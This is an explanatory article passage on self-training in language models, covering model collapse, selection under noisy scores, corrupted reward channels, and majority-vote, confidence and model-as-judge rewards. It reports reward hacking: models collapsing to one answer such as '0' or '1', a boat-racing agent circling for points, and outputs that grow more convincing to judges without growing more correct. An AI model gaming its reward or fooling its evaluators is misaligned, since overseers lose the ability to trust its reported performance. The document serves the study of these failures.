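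| Share of error removed per copy (α) | Typical random error | Error from the 0.02 mm bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm after 100 copies, still growing | 2 mm after 100 copies, still growing |
| 0.01 | settles near 0.71 mm | settles at 2 mm |
| 0.1 | settles near 0.23 mm | settles at 0.2 mm |
| 0.5 | settles near 0.12 mm | settles at 0.04 mm |

Even a very weak check limits the error, but the limit may be too high to be much use. With α = 0.01, the bias eventually causes as much error in the workshop's copies as it would over 100 unchecked copies.

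The equation also assumes that the outside bar is right. If the bar is half a millimetre too long, the rulers drift towards the bar's length and the check holds them there. The check is also weaker if the bar shares the workshop's errors. Suppose the other town renews its bar from the workshop's rulers, so that the bar carries nine tenths of any drift. The worker then sees only a tenth of the true gap, and a check that seems to have α = 0.1 really has α = 0.01.

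In this simplified model, the noise has the same size every time, one cut's error doesn't affect the next, and nobody chooses which rulers to keep. The equation doesn't give the value of α for a school or a language model, or show whether it is above zero.

### A check that fades away

Zenil and colleagues use a similar equation for a generative model, a program that learns to produce text or images like its training data. Let P be the distribution of real data (how often each kind of sentence occurs, for example) and Q(t) the distribution that the model produces in round t. Each new model learns from a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's output:

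Q(t+1) = α(t) × P + (1 − α(t)) × Q(t)

Here α(t) is the share of fresh data, which may change from round to round. Each round multiplies the initial mismatch by 1 − α, so the fraction left after t rounds is the product

β(t) = (1 − α(0)) × (1 − α(1)) × … × (1 − α(t−1)).

Suppose 30 per cent of real sentences are questions, but 50 per cent of the first model's sentences are. The initial error is 20 percentage points, and after t rounds it is 20 × β(t) percentage points.

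Whether the error disappears depends on how quickly the real data is phased out. If α(s) = 1/(s+2), the shares of real data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The product is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which simplifies to β(t) = 1/(t+1). The 20-point error falls to 0.2 points after 99 rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero. If α(s) = 1/(s+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product is then β(t) = (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which never falls below one half, so at least 10 points of the error always remain.

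The share of real data falls to zero in both cases, but the shares in the first schedule add up to a total that grows without limit, while those in the second add up to less than 0.65. An earlier version of the paper, Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026), claimed to prove that a self-training system inevitably degenerates as the share of fresh data approaches zero. The later version withdraws this as a general law and disclaims any universal impossibility theorem. It emphasizes cumulative correction, sample size and what the system retains.

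The first schedule is still less safe than it looks in the exact mixture model, which leaves out fresh noise. If the ruler workshop used that schedule, any error in the first ruler would fade away, but the random errors of later cuts would add up to about 0.58 mm after 100 copies, compared with 1 mm with no check at all. The 0.02 mm bias would add about another 1 mm. Both would keep growing, because by the hundredth copy the check removes only about 1 per cent of the error. To stop the random error growing, the variance of the fresh noise (its typical size squared) would have to shrink at least as fast as α does. A developer might do this by using a larger sample each round.

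The mixture model assumes a fixed P and a learner that can reproduce any mixture exactly. Real training involves selective data, changing goals and models that can't fit everything. Zenil and colleagues present the equations as a way to isolate mechanisms, and their conclusions hold only for the loops they specify.

When α is zero and the copying is exact, Q(t+1) = Q(t), so the model neither improves nor gets worse. A small simulation in the same paper came close to this. Learners had to identify the short program that generated a sequence. Those that trained only on their own predictions stayed at about 54 per cent accuracy on an outside test and found the right program in 2 per cent of cases. Those given randomly chosen, independently verified observations reached 99 per cent accuracy and found the program in 87.5 per cent of cases. When learners could choose which observations to have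 verified, they found it every time. All three groups ended up perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency could not distinguish them.

### Models trained on their own output

In practice a model learns from a finite sample, so it doesn't copy its predecessor exactly. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model produces, and the next model trains on a sample of a thousand words. The word has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, a model that only reproduces words from its sample will never use it, and neither will its successors. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety *model collapse*.

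Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with experiments first described in 2023 and published in 2024. They trained each model on its predecessor's output and kept the amount of data the same from round to round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether developers would really throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data each round with accumulating it, which keeps the original real data and every later batch in the training set.

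Their mathematics covers a simple case, linear regression. A program fits a straight-line relation to some data, uses it to generate new data with random noise added, fits a new line to those, and so on. If each batch replaces the last, the error on real data after n rounds is n times the first round's error. If the batches accumulate, it is the first round's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

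which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error is 100 times its first value in one case and 1.63 times in the other.

Accumulating data limits the error by diluting the noise in each new batch. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much as it would alone. The error is a squared quantity, so this noise adds only 1/i² as much to it. Accumulation adds no new information about the real data, and in this model the error never falls below its first value.

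The larger amount of data does not fully explain why accumulation does better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested an intermediate case in which each round's data are entirely synthetic but the amount grows as fast as it does under accumulation. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It reaches about five times its first value after 100 rounds and has no upper limit.

In the workshop, accumulating would mean keeping every ruler, including the accurate original, and cutting each new one to the average length of them all. With 0.1 mm of random error per cut, the typical error never exceeds about 0.13 mm. But the theorem assumes noise that averages out to zero. If a worker always cut 0.02 mm too long, the rulers would still be about 0.1 mm off after 100 copies, and the error would keep growing without limit, though very slowly.

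Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error in every configuration they tried. After eight rounds of replacement, one model wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated instead, the error stayed level or fell. Larger language models had written the original stories, so "real" here means only that they came first. In models that generate images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. In another group's experiment, cited in the paper, a different kind of model was trained on much less data, and quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

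Later work suggests that accumulation is a more limited remedy. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that it can fill the training set with so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on the real data alone. The paper also cites a result that collapse can be avoided if only a small proportion of synthetic data from the latest model is added. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real distribution, and its remedies include regularly adding new real data, which corresponds to α > 0.

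Researchers use "collapse" for several things, including error that grows without limit, a loss of variety and the amplification of small flaws, so a remedy for one may not work for another. These models also leave out judgement of quality. A developer who discards bad outputs before training on the rest adds information that the sampling equations don't contain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that demonstrated self-improvement has been strongest where the test of quality was strongest, on a scale from a model's own assessment (weakest) to formal proof checkers (strongest).

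### Picking the highest score

Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, each score is the version's true quality plus a measurement error. Assume the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

In a simple model, a system scores 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the version's true value and a measurement error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 draws from that distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 3.55. Measurement error accounts for half the variance in the scores, so the winner's true value averages only half its score, about 1.77. With perfect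 measurement, it would average 2.51.

A wider search increases both the true value of the top scorer and the amount by which its score overstates that value. The best of 10 scores about 2.18 and has a true value of 1.09, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.45 and has a true value of 2.72. With errors of this kind, searching further always helps, as long as nobody mistakes the score for the true value.

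The developer can discover the exaggeration by retesting the winner, but only if the second test's error is independent of the first's. The winner will then score about 1.77 on average. If the error comes from a fixed bias, such as a judge that gives higher scores to confident closing lines, the winner will score 3.55 every time the developer retests it.

The quirk does more damage when each round starts from the previous round's winner. Suppose the new versions vary around that winner, in both quality and appeal to the quirk, as much as the first hundred did. Each round then adds 3.55 to the score but only 1.77 to the quality, so the gap between them keeps growing. After ten rounds, the score has risen by about 35 and the quality by about 18.

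The results change if errors can be extreme. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value rises. A bell curve's tail falls much faster. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely explanation is that one of them is extreme, rather than that both are fairly large.

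If quality is distributed as before but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, about one error in a hundred exceeds 30, more than any difference in quality could offset. The top-scoring candidate out of 100 now has a true quality of only about 0.06, and the top scorer out of 1,000 only about 0.006. The developer ends up with an almost average program that happened to trigger a huge error. Testing more candidates makes this outcome more likely, so a modest search would have produced a better program.

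If quality has a heavier tail than error, the top scorer may well be excellent, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes cases in which true value keeps rising despite a flawed reward. But the paper finds that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a common safeguard in training language models, doesn't solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

All these calculations assume that quality and error are independent, and that somebody knows the shape of both curves. The second assumption is hard to meet because the errors that matter most are rare. A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs may not include any of them, and an intensive search for high scores is likely to find them first.

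### What an agent can learn from a false reward

Sometimes a reward signal is wrong in the same way every time, so collecting more of it doesn't reveal the error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it lost every race.

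Everitt and colleagues model an agent that moves among states, the situations it can be in. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one in some states. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent earns than it could have earned if it had known the facts.

Their "no free lunch" theorem covers the case in which nobody can rule out any pattern of true rewards or any pattern of corruption. The worst-case regret of every possible agent is then at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof runs as follows:

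1. Take any world, and build its mirror image by changing every true reward r into 1 − r.
2. Choose the corruption in the mirror world so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before.
3. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. Over 100 steps, an agent that earns 80 points of true reward in one world therefore earns 20 in the other. The two always add up to 100.

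Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. A person can see that the shower reward is false. The robot has no more reason to believe this than to believe that the shower reward is true and the reward for baking cakes is false, and no strategy can do well in both cases.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. It then makes the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that most states offer a decent reward. Even then, there are worlds in which two sensible agents do almost as badly as possible in the long run. One agent pursues the observed reward, while the other uses it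 only as evidence and pursues its best estimate of the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step.

Limiting the size of each error would also keep a judge's score close to the truth, but Everitt and colleagues reject that assumption because their own examples violate it. In one of them, the lagoon gave a very high observed reward but a true reward of zero.

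"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" traces an agent's failure to detect false rewards to how it gets its information. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so when a corrupt state exaggerates its own reward, the agent has no evidence from other states to contradict it. Urn models of policing have a similar structure, since patrols record crime mainly in the places they were sent because of earlier records.

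The proposed remedy is *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a supervisor back in the laboratory could tell a robot what standing in the shower is worth. The agent might also learn from an expert's choices or from stories about situations it isn't in.

Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and an ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading might be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can get readings for both states from each state. If the readings are 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for either reading to be false.

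Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent then learns every true reward in a finite expected time, and that its average regret falls to zero. With q = 2, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at most two of the observations are wrong and the majority gives the true reward.

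All of this depends on the limit q. If every viewpoint could be corrupt in a consistent way, the agent couldn't distinguish that from a world with no corruption, and the impossibility result would apply again. Assuming a limit suits a faulty sensor, which distorts what the agent perceives in one place. It suits a biased supervisor less well, because the same bias may be present everywhere the agent goes. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among high-reward states, as a quantilizer does. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

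Independent viewpoints are also hard to count when the observers are language models. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 model versions on predicting the next digit in simple sequences, and compared how their predictions departed from the rules behind the sequences. These departures correlated more strongly between models of the same family (0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). They call this comparison exploratory because they chose it after seeing another result, and they warn that their method may have produced part of the correlation. If the pattern holds, five judges from one family provide fewer than five independent votes.

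## Experiments in which models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model often gives conflicting answers when asked the same hard question many times, and developers can train it by rewarding the answer it gives most often. Regnault only compared his thermometers, but these developers also adjust the model so that its answers agree more often.

### How a vote becomes a reward

Majority-vote self-training repeats four steps:

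1. Sample. The model writes several answers to a question, typically between 8 and 64.
2. Vote. A program reads the final result of each answer and finds the commonest.
3. Reward. Answers that match the commonest result earn 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. Update. Training makes the answers that earned 1 more probable. The changed model then casts the votes in the next round.

Suppose a developer asks a model for 37 × 43, which is 1,591. Three of its eight answers are 1,591 and the other five are all different wrong numbers, such as 1,581 and 1,691, so 1,591 wins the vote. The average reward is 0.375, so the right answers are 0.625 above it and the wrong ones 0.375 below. An answer key would have produced the same rewards, even though most of the model's answers were wrong.

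Now suppose the question is what a shirt cost before a 20 per cent discount brought it down to £80. The right answer is £100. Five of the eight answers are £96, the result of adding 20 per cent to £80, two are £100 and one is £64. £96 wins the vote. The reward for each £96 answer is 0.375 above the average and the reward for each £100 answer is 0.625 below it, so training makes the right answer rarer.

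A majority vote among a model's answers works well when its mistakes vary. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over twelve wrong answers, it gives each wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. In 32 samples, the right answer appears about 13 times and each wrong one about once or twice, so the vote is almost always right. Researchers use the term generation-verification gap when a method of picking answers is right more often than the model that writes them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gap on three sets of competition problems, where the majority answer was right more often than individual answers were on average.

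For a single question, training with enough samples favours whichever answer starts ahead. The leading answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so if the leader has a share p of the votes, the average reward is also p. The leader's reward is then 1 − p above the average and every rival's is p below it, so the leader's share keeps growing. If a wrong answer starts at 40 per cent and the right one at 35, and each round doubles the leader's odds against all the others combined, then after five rounds the wrong answer has about 96 per cent and the right one less than 3. With fewer samples, chance can change which answer leads. With 32 samples, the right answer would still win the first vote about a third of the time.

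### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. At each training step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from a collection called MATH, 919 from past papers of an American school competition called AIME, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. For comparison, they trained other copies on the true answers. They tested all the copies on recent competition papers that they had kept out of training.

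At their best, the copies trained by voting roughly doubled the original model's test scores. On MATH and AIME, they did about as well as the copies trained on true answers. On DAPO, both methods improved at a similar pace at first, but the voting copy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the score that the copy trained on true answers eventually reached. The voting copy's accuracy then collapsed, while the other copy kept improving.

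As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The model's answers suddenly agreed with one another far more often, and the model moved sharply away from its starting point, despite a small penalty for doing so. After 1,200 steps it answered "1" to every question, along with a few incoherent words. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. (The right answer is 8.)

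Accuracy collapsed early in training on DAPO. One pass through the set takes nearly 1,100 steps at 16 problems a step, so the model had seen only about half of the problems when its accuracy peaked. On the easier MATH set, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

Some of the early gain may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model sometimes ran out of space before reaching a result. An unfinished answer can't match the majority, so the vote rewards the model simply for finishing.

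### Why one answer to everything scores best

The reward measures agreement, so a model gets the maximum score of 1 whenever all its answers to a question are the same. A model that always answered "1" would therefore score as well as a model that solved every problem correctly every time. A model that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would score only 0.8, so training would favour the model that always answered "1" over the one that was usually right.

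The model collapses to one answer because it uses the same weights for every question. If "1" wins the vote on a few hard problems, where the model's guesses are scattered, training can make "1" more likely on other problems too. If training on one question didn't affect the others, voting would only reinforce each question's early favourite. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, becoming consistent is easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

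Their experiment with a very small training set fits this explanation. They trained a model by voting on 30 AIME problems, then tested it on the same problems. It settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers think the model reached agreement on all 30, and so stopped learning, before it found a shortcut that worked on every problem.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a collapse in which the model could still reason correctly but gave wrong final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, by majority vote on science problems. Late in training, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. It correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. On a problem about the maximum speed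 of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other answers to the same problem were also 0.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in mathematics. A model trained by voting correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142, then concluded that the value was 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem.

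Anyone who read a few of these answers would notice the collapse, even without an answer key. A misconception shared across answers is harder to spot. If a model gradually became certain that the shirt had cost £96, its answers would agree more and more, with no sudden jump, and its reasoning would look fluent. The same might happen if it were learning the right method.

### Confidence as the reward

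Developers can also reward a model for being sure of its words, without comparing its answers. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread, averaged over the whole answer. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split about 0.51 and a 99–1 split about 1.61. The score has no upper limit, so the model can always increase its reward by becoming more certain.

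A model is often more confident when it is right, so its confidence can be informative. But repetition can also make a model confident, because the next word is easy to predict once a phrase has appeared several times in a row. In an example from *Co-rewarding*, a model trained with a closely related reward repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Even a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which remained stable under majority voting on maths problems, collapsed after about 200 steps when they rewarded its confidence instead.

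### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy for the collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to track accuracy. The model's performance peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved most of the gain.

This check can use a small set of problems because it only has to detect a large fall. A set of 174 problems would probably not reveal a decline of one or two percentage points. Early stopping saves the best model that voting has produced so far, but it doesn't correct the reward. On DAPO, that model still performed well below one trained on true answers.

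In another remedy, which needs no true answers, the researchers had the original model vote on every problem and used the saved results as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as with repeated voting. Some of the saved answers were wrong, but the answers varied from problem to problem, so a model that always answered "1" would usually be marked wrong. The result suggests that updating the votes during training added little to what the original model's votes already contained.

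Rahman and colleagues found that models can sometimes improve even when the fixed answer key used to reward them contains many errors. They replaced a share of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70 per cent of the key corrupted. Meta's Llama models got worse once half of it was wrong, as did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs and grids.

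Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO and trained on it for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy did not collapse, and it reached levels comparable to those from training on all of DAPO with true answers. The method worked even when they identified the easy problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, without using true answers. Agreement quickly settled at around 90 per cent, which left the model little to learn from and little to gain from a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

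### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

*Co-rewarding* tries to make agreement harder to fake. In one version, another language model rewords each question. The model in training answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each is treated as the correct answer to the other. This can expose answers that depend on the wording. But a model that answers £96 to the shirt question will probably do so however the question is phrased, and a model that always answers 0 still gets full reward. This version remained stable on MATH but collapsed on a set of about 14,000 DAPO problems.

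Having more questions may explain part of the benefit. Qwen3-8B scored 81.2 per cent on a standard test when each wording supplied the answer key for the other, and 80.2 per cent when the researchers pooled both wordings and used ordinary voting within each.

In a second version, a slowly changing copy of the model acts as a teacher and casts the votes. At each step the teacher's weights move towards the student's, by 1 per cent of the gap at first and by much less later. If the student suddenly starts answering 0 to everything, the teacher still gives varied answers, so the student loses reward. This version remained stable on both training sets.

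The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, after training on the DAPO problems.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Votes across rephrased questions | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
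| Votes from a slow teacher | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |

The slow teacher beat ordinary voting for all three models. It did as well as training on true answers for Llama, but scored about six points lower for the Qwen models. The figures for voting and self-certainty probably come from earlier in training, because they look better than the paper's training curves, where both methods collapsed. If the researchers chose those points by watching accuracy on their monitoring questions, which came from the same pool as MATH500, true answers influenced the comparison after all.

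On GSM8K, an easier test of school word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 94 per cent when trained with the slow teacher and 87 per cent when trained with true answers. But the untrained model had scored only 28 per cent there, despite scoring 72 per cent on MATH500. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the required format.

A slowly updated teacher makes the shortcut harder to reach, but it doesn't lower the model's reward once the teacher has learned the shortcut too. The graphs of training on DAPO cover about 300 steps, after which the original model would still account for about a fifth of the teacher's weights. If the same schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps, that share would be below 1 per cent. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method would remain stable in much longer runs. Combining the teacher with rephrased questions improved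 some scores slightly.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* bases the reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a solution, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer it has proposed. The reward is higher if most steps favour the solution's final answer, and if any steps that favour a different answer come early. The model also gets a bonus for unlikely wording, to encourage exploration.

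Correct solutions tended to settle on their answer sooner than incorrect ones. But the improvement over ordinary voting was small. A Llama model scored 51.2 per cent on MATH500, against 51.0 with ordinary voting, a difference of one problem. If every solution ends with the answer 0, no step can favour a different answer, so the part of the reward that measures consistency is still at its maximum.

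### How far the results extend beyond Qwen and mathematics

All of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments used Qwen models and maths problems. But their results held for a second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which is larger and not specialised in mathematics. That model was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME, and collapsed on DAPO.

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models and found that only the maths-specialised Qwen models benefited reliably from majority voting on both maths and science. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on maths even as its reward rose. In *Co-rewarding*, the same model rose from 39.2 to 46.8 per cent on MATH500 after training with majority voting on the MATH problems. The two studies used different training problems and settings, so neither result shows how Llama models behave in general.

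Gains in Qwen models are also hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as rewards based on true answers did. An improvement under voting therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the information in the votes. Training may partly have brought out abilities the model already had.

To see why Llama did worse, Rahman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on eight maths problems with correct answers. Llama reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a maths-specialised Qwen model took about 300. Yet Llama gained only 11 percentage points on MATH500, compared with 30 for Qwen. Llama's correct answers more often came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked only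 a small number of its judgements by hand.

They then prepared a Llama model more thoroughly before training it by vote, first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Majority voting then improved its performance on maths and science tests. When they gave it the same problems with only the final solutions, without the reasoning, voting produced no substantial improvement. The researchers had kept only worked solutions that reached the correct answer, so the model had learned from an outside check before it began voting.

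## Experiments in which a model is graded by a model

Majority voting only works when a program can compare the answers, such as numbers. It can't grade an essay or a long proof, because no two answers will match. A judge model can grade anything it can read, so developers can use its grades as the reward for almost any task. But a judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer that looks right, and training then makes such answers more common.

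### From reward models to self-rewarding models

Developers first met this problem with reward models trained on people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of optimising a language model too hard for high scores from a fixed reward model. Having people grade every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model to score well with one of the smaller models. The scores from the smaller model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

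One of their methods was to sample many answers and keep the one that the imitation scored highest. The large model's score then followed a simple curve. If d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, the gain is

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10. The imitation never changed, so optimisation pressure alone made it misleading.

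*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that graded its own answers instead of relying on a separate reward model. It learned to prefer the answers it had graded highly, and the new version then graded the next round. Over three rounds, the model improved at following instructions and at grading. But a main test of instruction following used another language model, GPT-4, to choose the better of two answers, and such a test can't reveal an error that GPT-4 shares with the model.

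### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared a model's grades for its own answers with an answer key that played no part in the grading or the training. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, and the school word problems of GSM8K. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. A grade of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
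3. The training program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same problem, and makes the accepted one more probable relative to the other.
4. The changed model starts the next round.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of the model's answers to 1,319 other problems, up from 72 per cent. Accuracy, measured against the answer key, stayed at about 20 per cent. These figures are averages over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy didn't change measurably.

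The judge was the same model that was being trained, so it might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. In a sample of 128 problems, the original model accepted 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic.

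A control run replaced the judge's grades with the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the inflation. It also shows that the model could learn little in so short a run, even with true answers, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

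### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

share accepted = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f.

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

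gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The table applies the rates to 1,000 answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 209 | 202 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |

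The judge's error rates after training, taken from the most conservative of the three runs, give a gap of about 0.72. The average gap over all three runs was 0.74. About 70 per cent of the gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers.

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, because a judge can accept at most all of the answers. When a model is usually right, the gap is therefore small even if the judge is poor. When Zhou let the model reason at length before answering, its initial accuracy was 84 per cent and the gap after training was 0.09. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have greatly overestimated how good the judge was.

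### Judges from other families

To test whether a different judge would catch the errors, Zhou gave the same answers to other models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
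| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44 | 55 |

Training used only the model's own judge, but every judge came to accept more wrong answers. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer grades how plausible an answer looks, and that different judges rate the same things as plausible.

A panel of such judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time. In this example they do so 26 per cent of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, that figure rises to 51 per cent. Requiring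 two votes instead of three doesn't help, and neither does any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

In the experiment itself, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers after training. If their verdicts had been independent, all three would have accepted about 497, given how often each accepted wrong answers. The judges' leniency therefore accounts for most of the unanimous mistakes, and correlation between their verdicts raised the number by about a sixth. Correlation mattered more when judges graded computer programs. Three judges unanimously accepted 16 per cent of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as independent verdicts would give.

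Zhou also used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward. Accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou next told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the model's answer if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers in the 128-problem sample, or about 65 of about 90. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and could accept the model's answer only if the two matched. It then accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, or about one, even though it could still see the model's answer.

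A test on all 1,319 problems gave a similar result. This time the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. It accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers and 97 per cent of the right ones.

A judge that solves the problem itself accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, as long as the answer it is grading doesn't influence its solution. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of these problems when it acted as the judge, so the limit is 7 per cent.

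The experiment's setup makes these results less surprising. The model got only 20 per cent right because Zhou had switched off its usual reasoning, so a judge that solved the problems properly was almost as good as an answer key. That judge may also have had more room to reason. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma as the model, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens per answer, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning.

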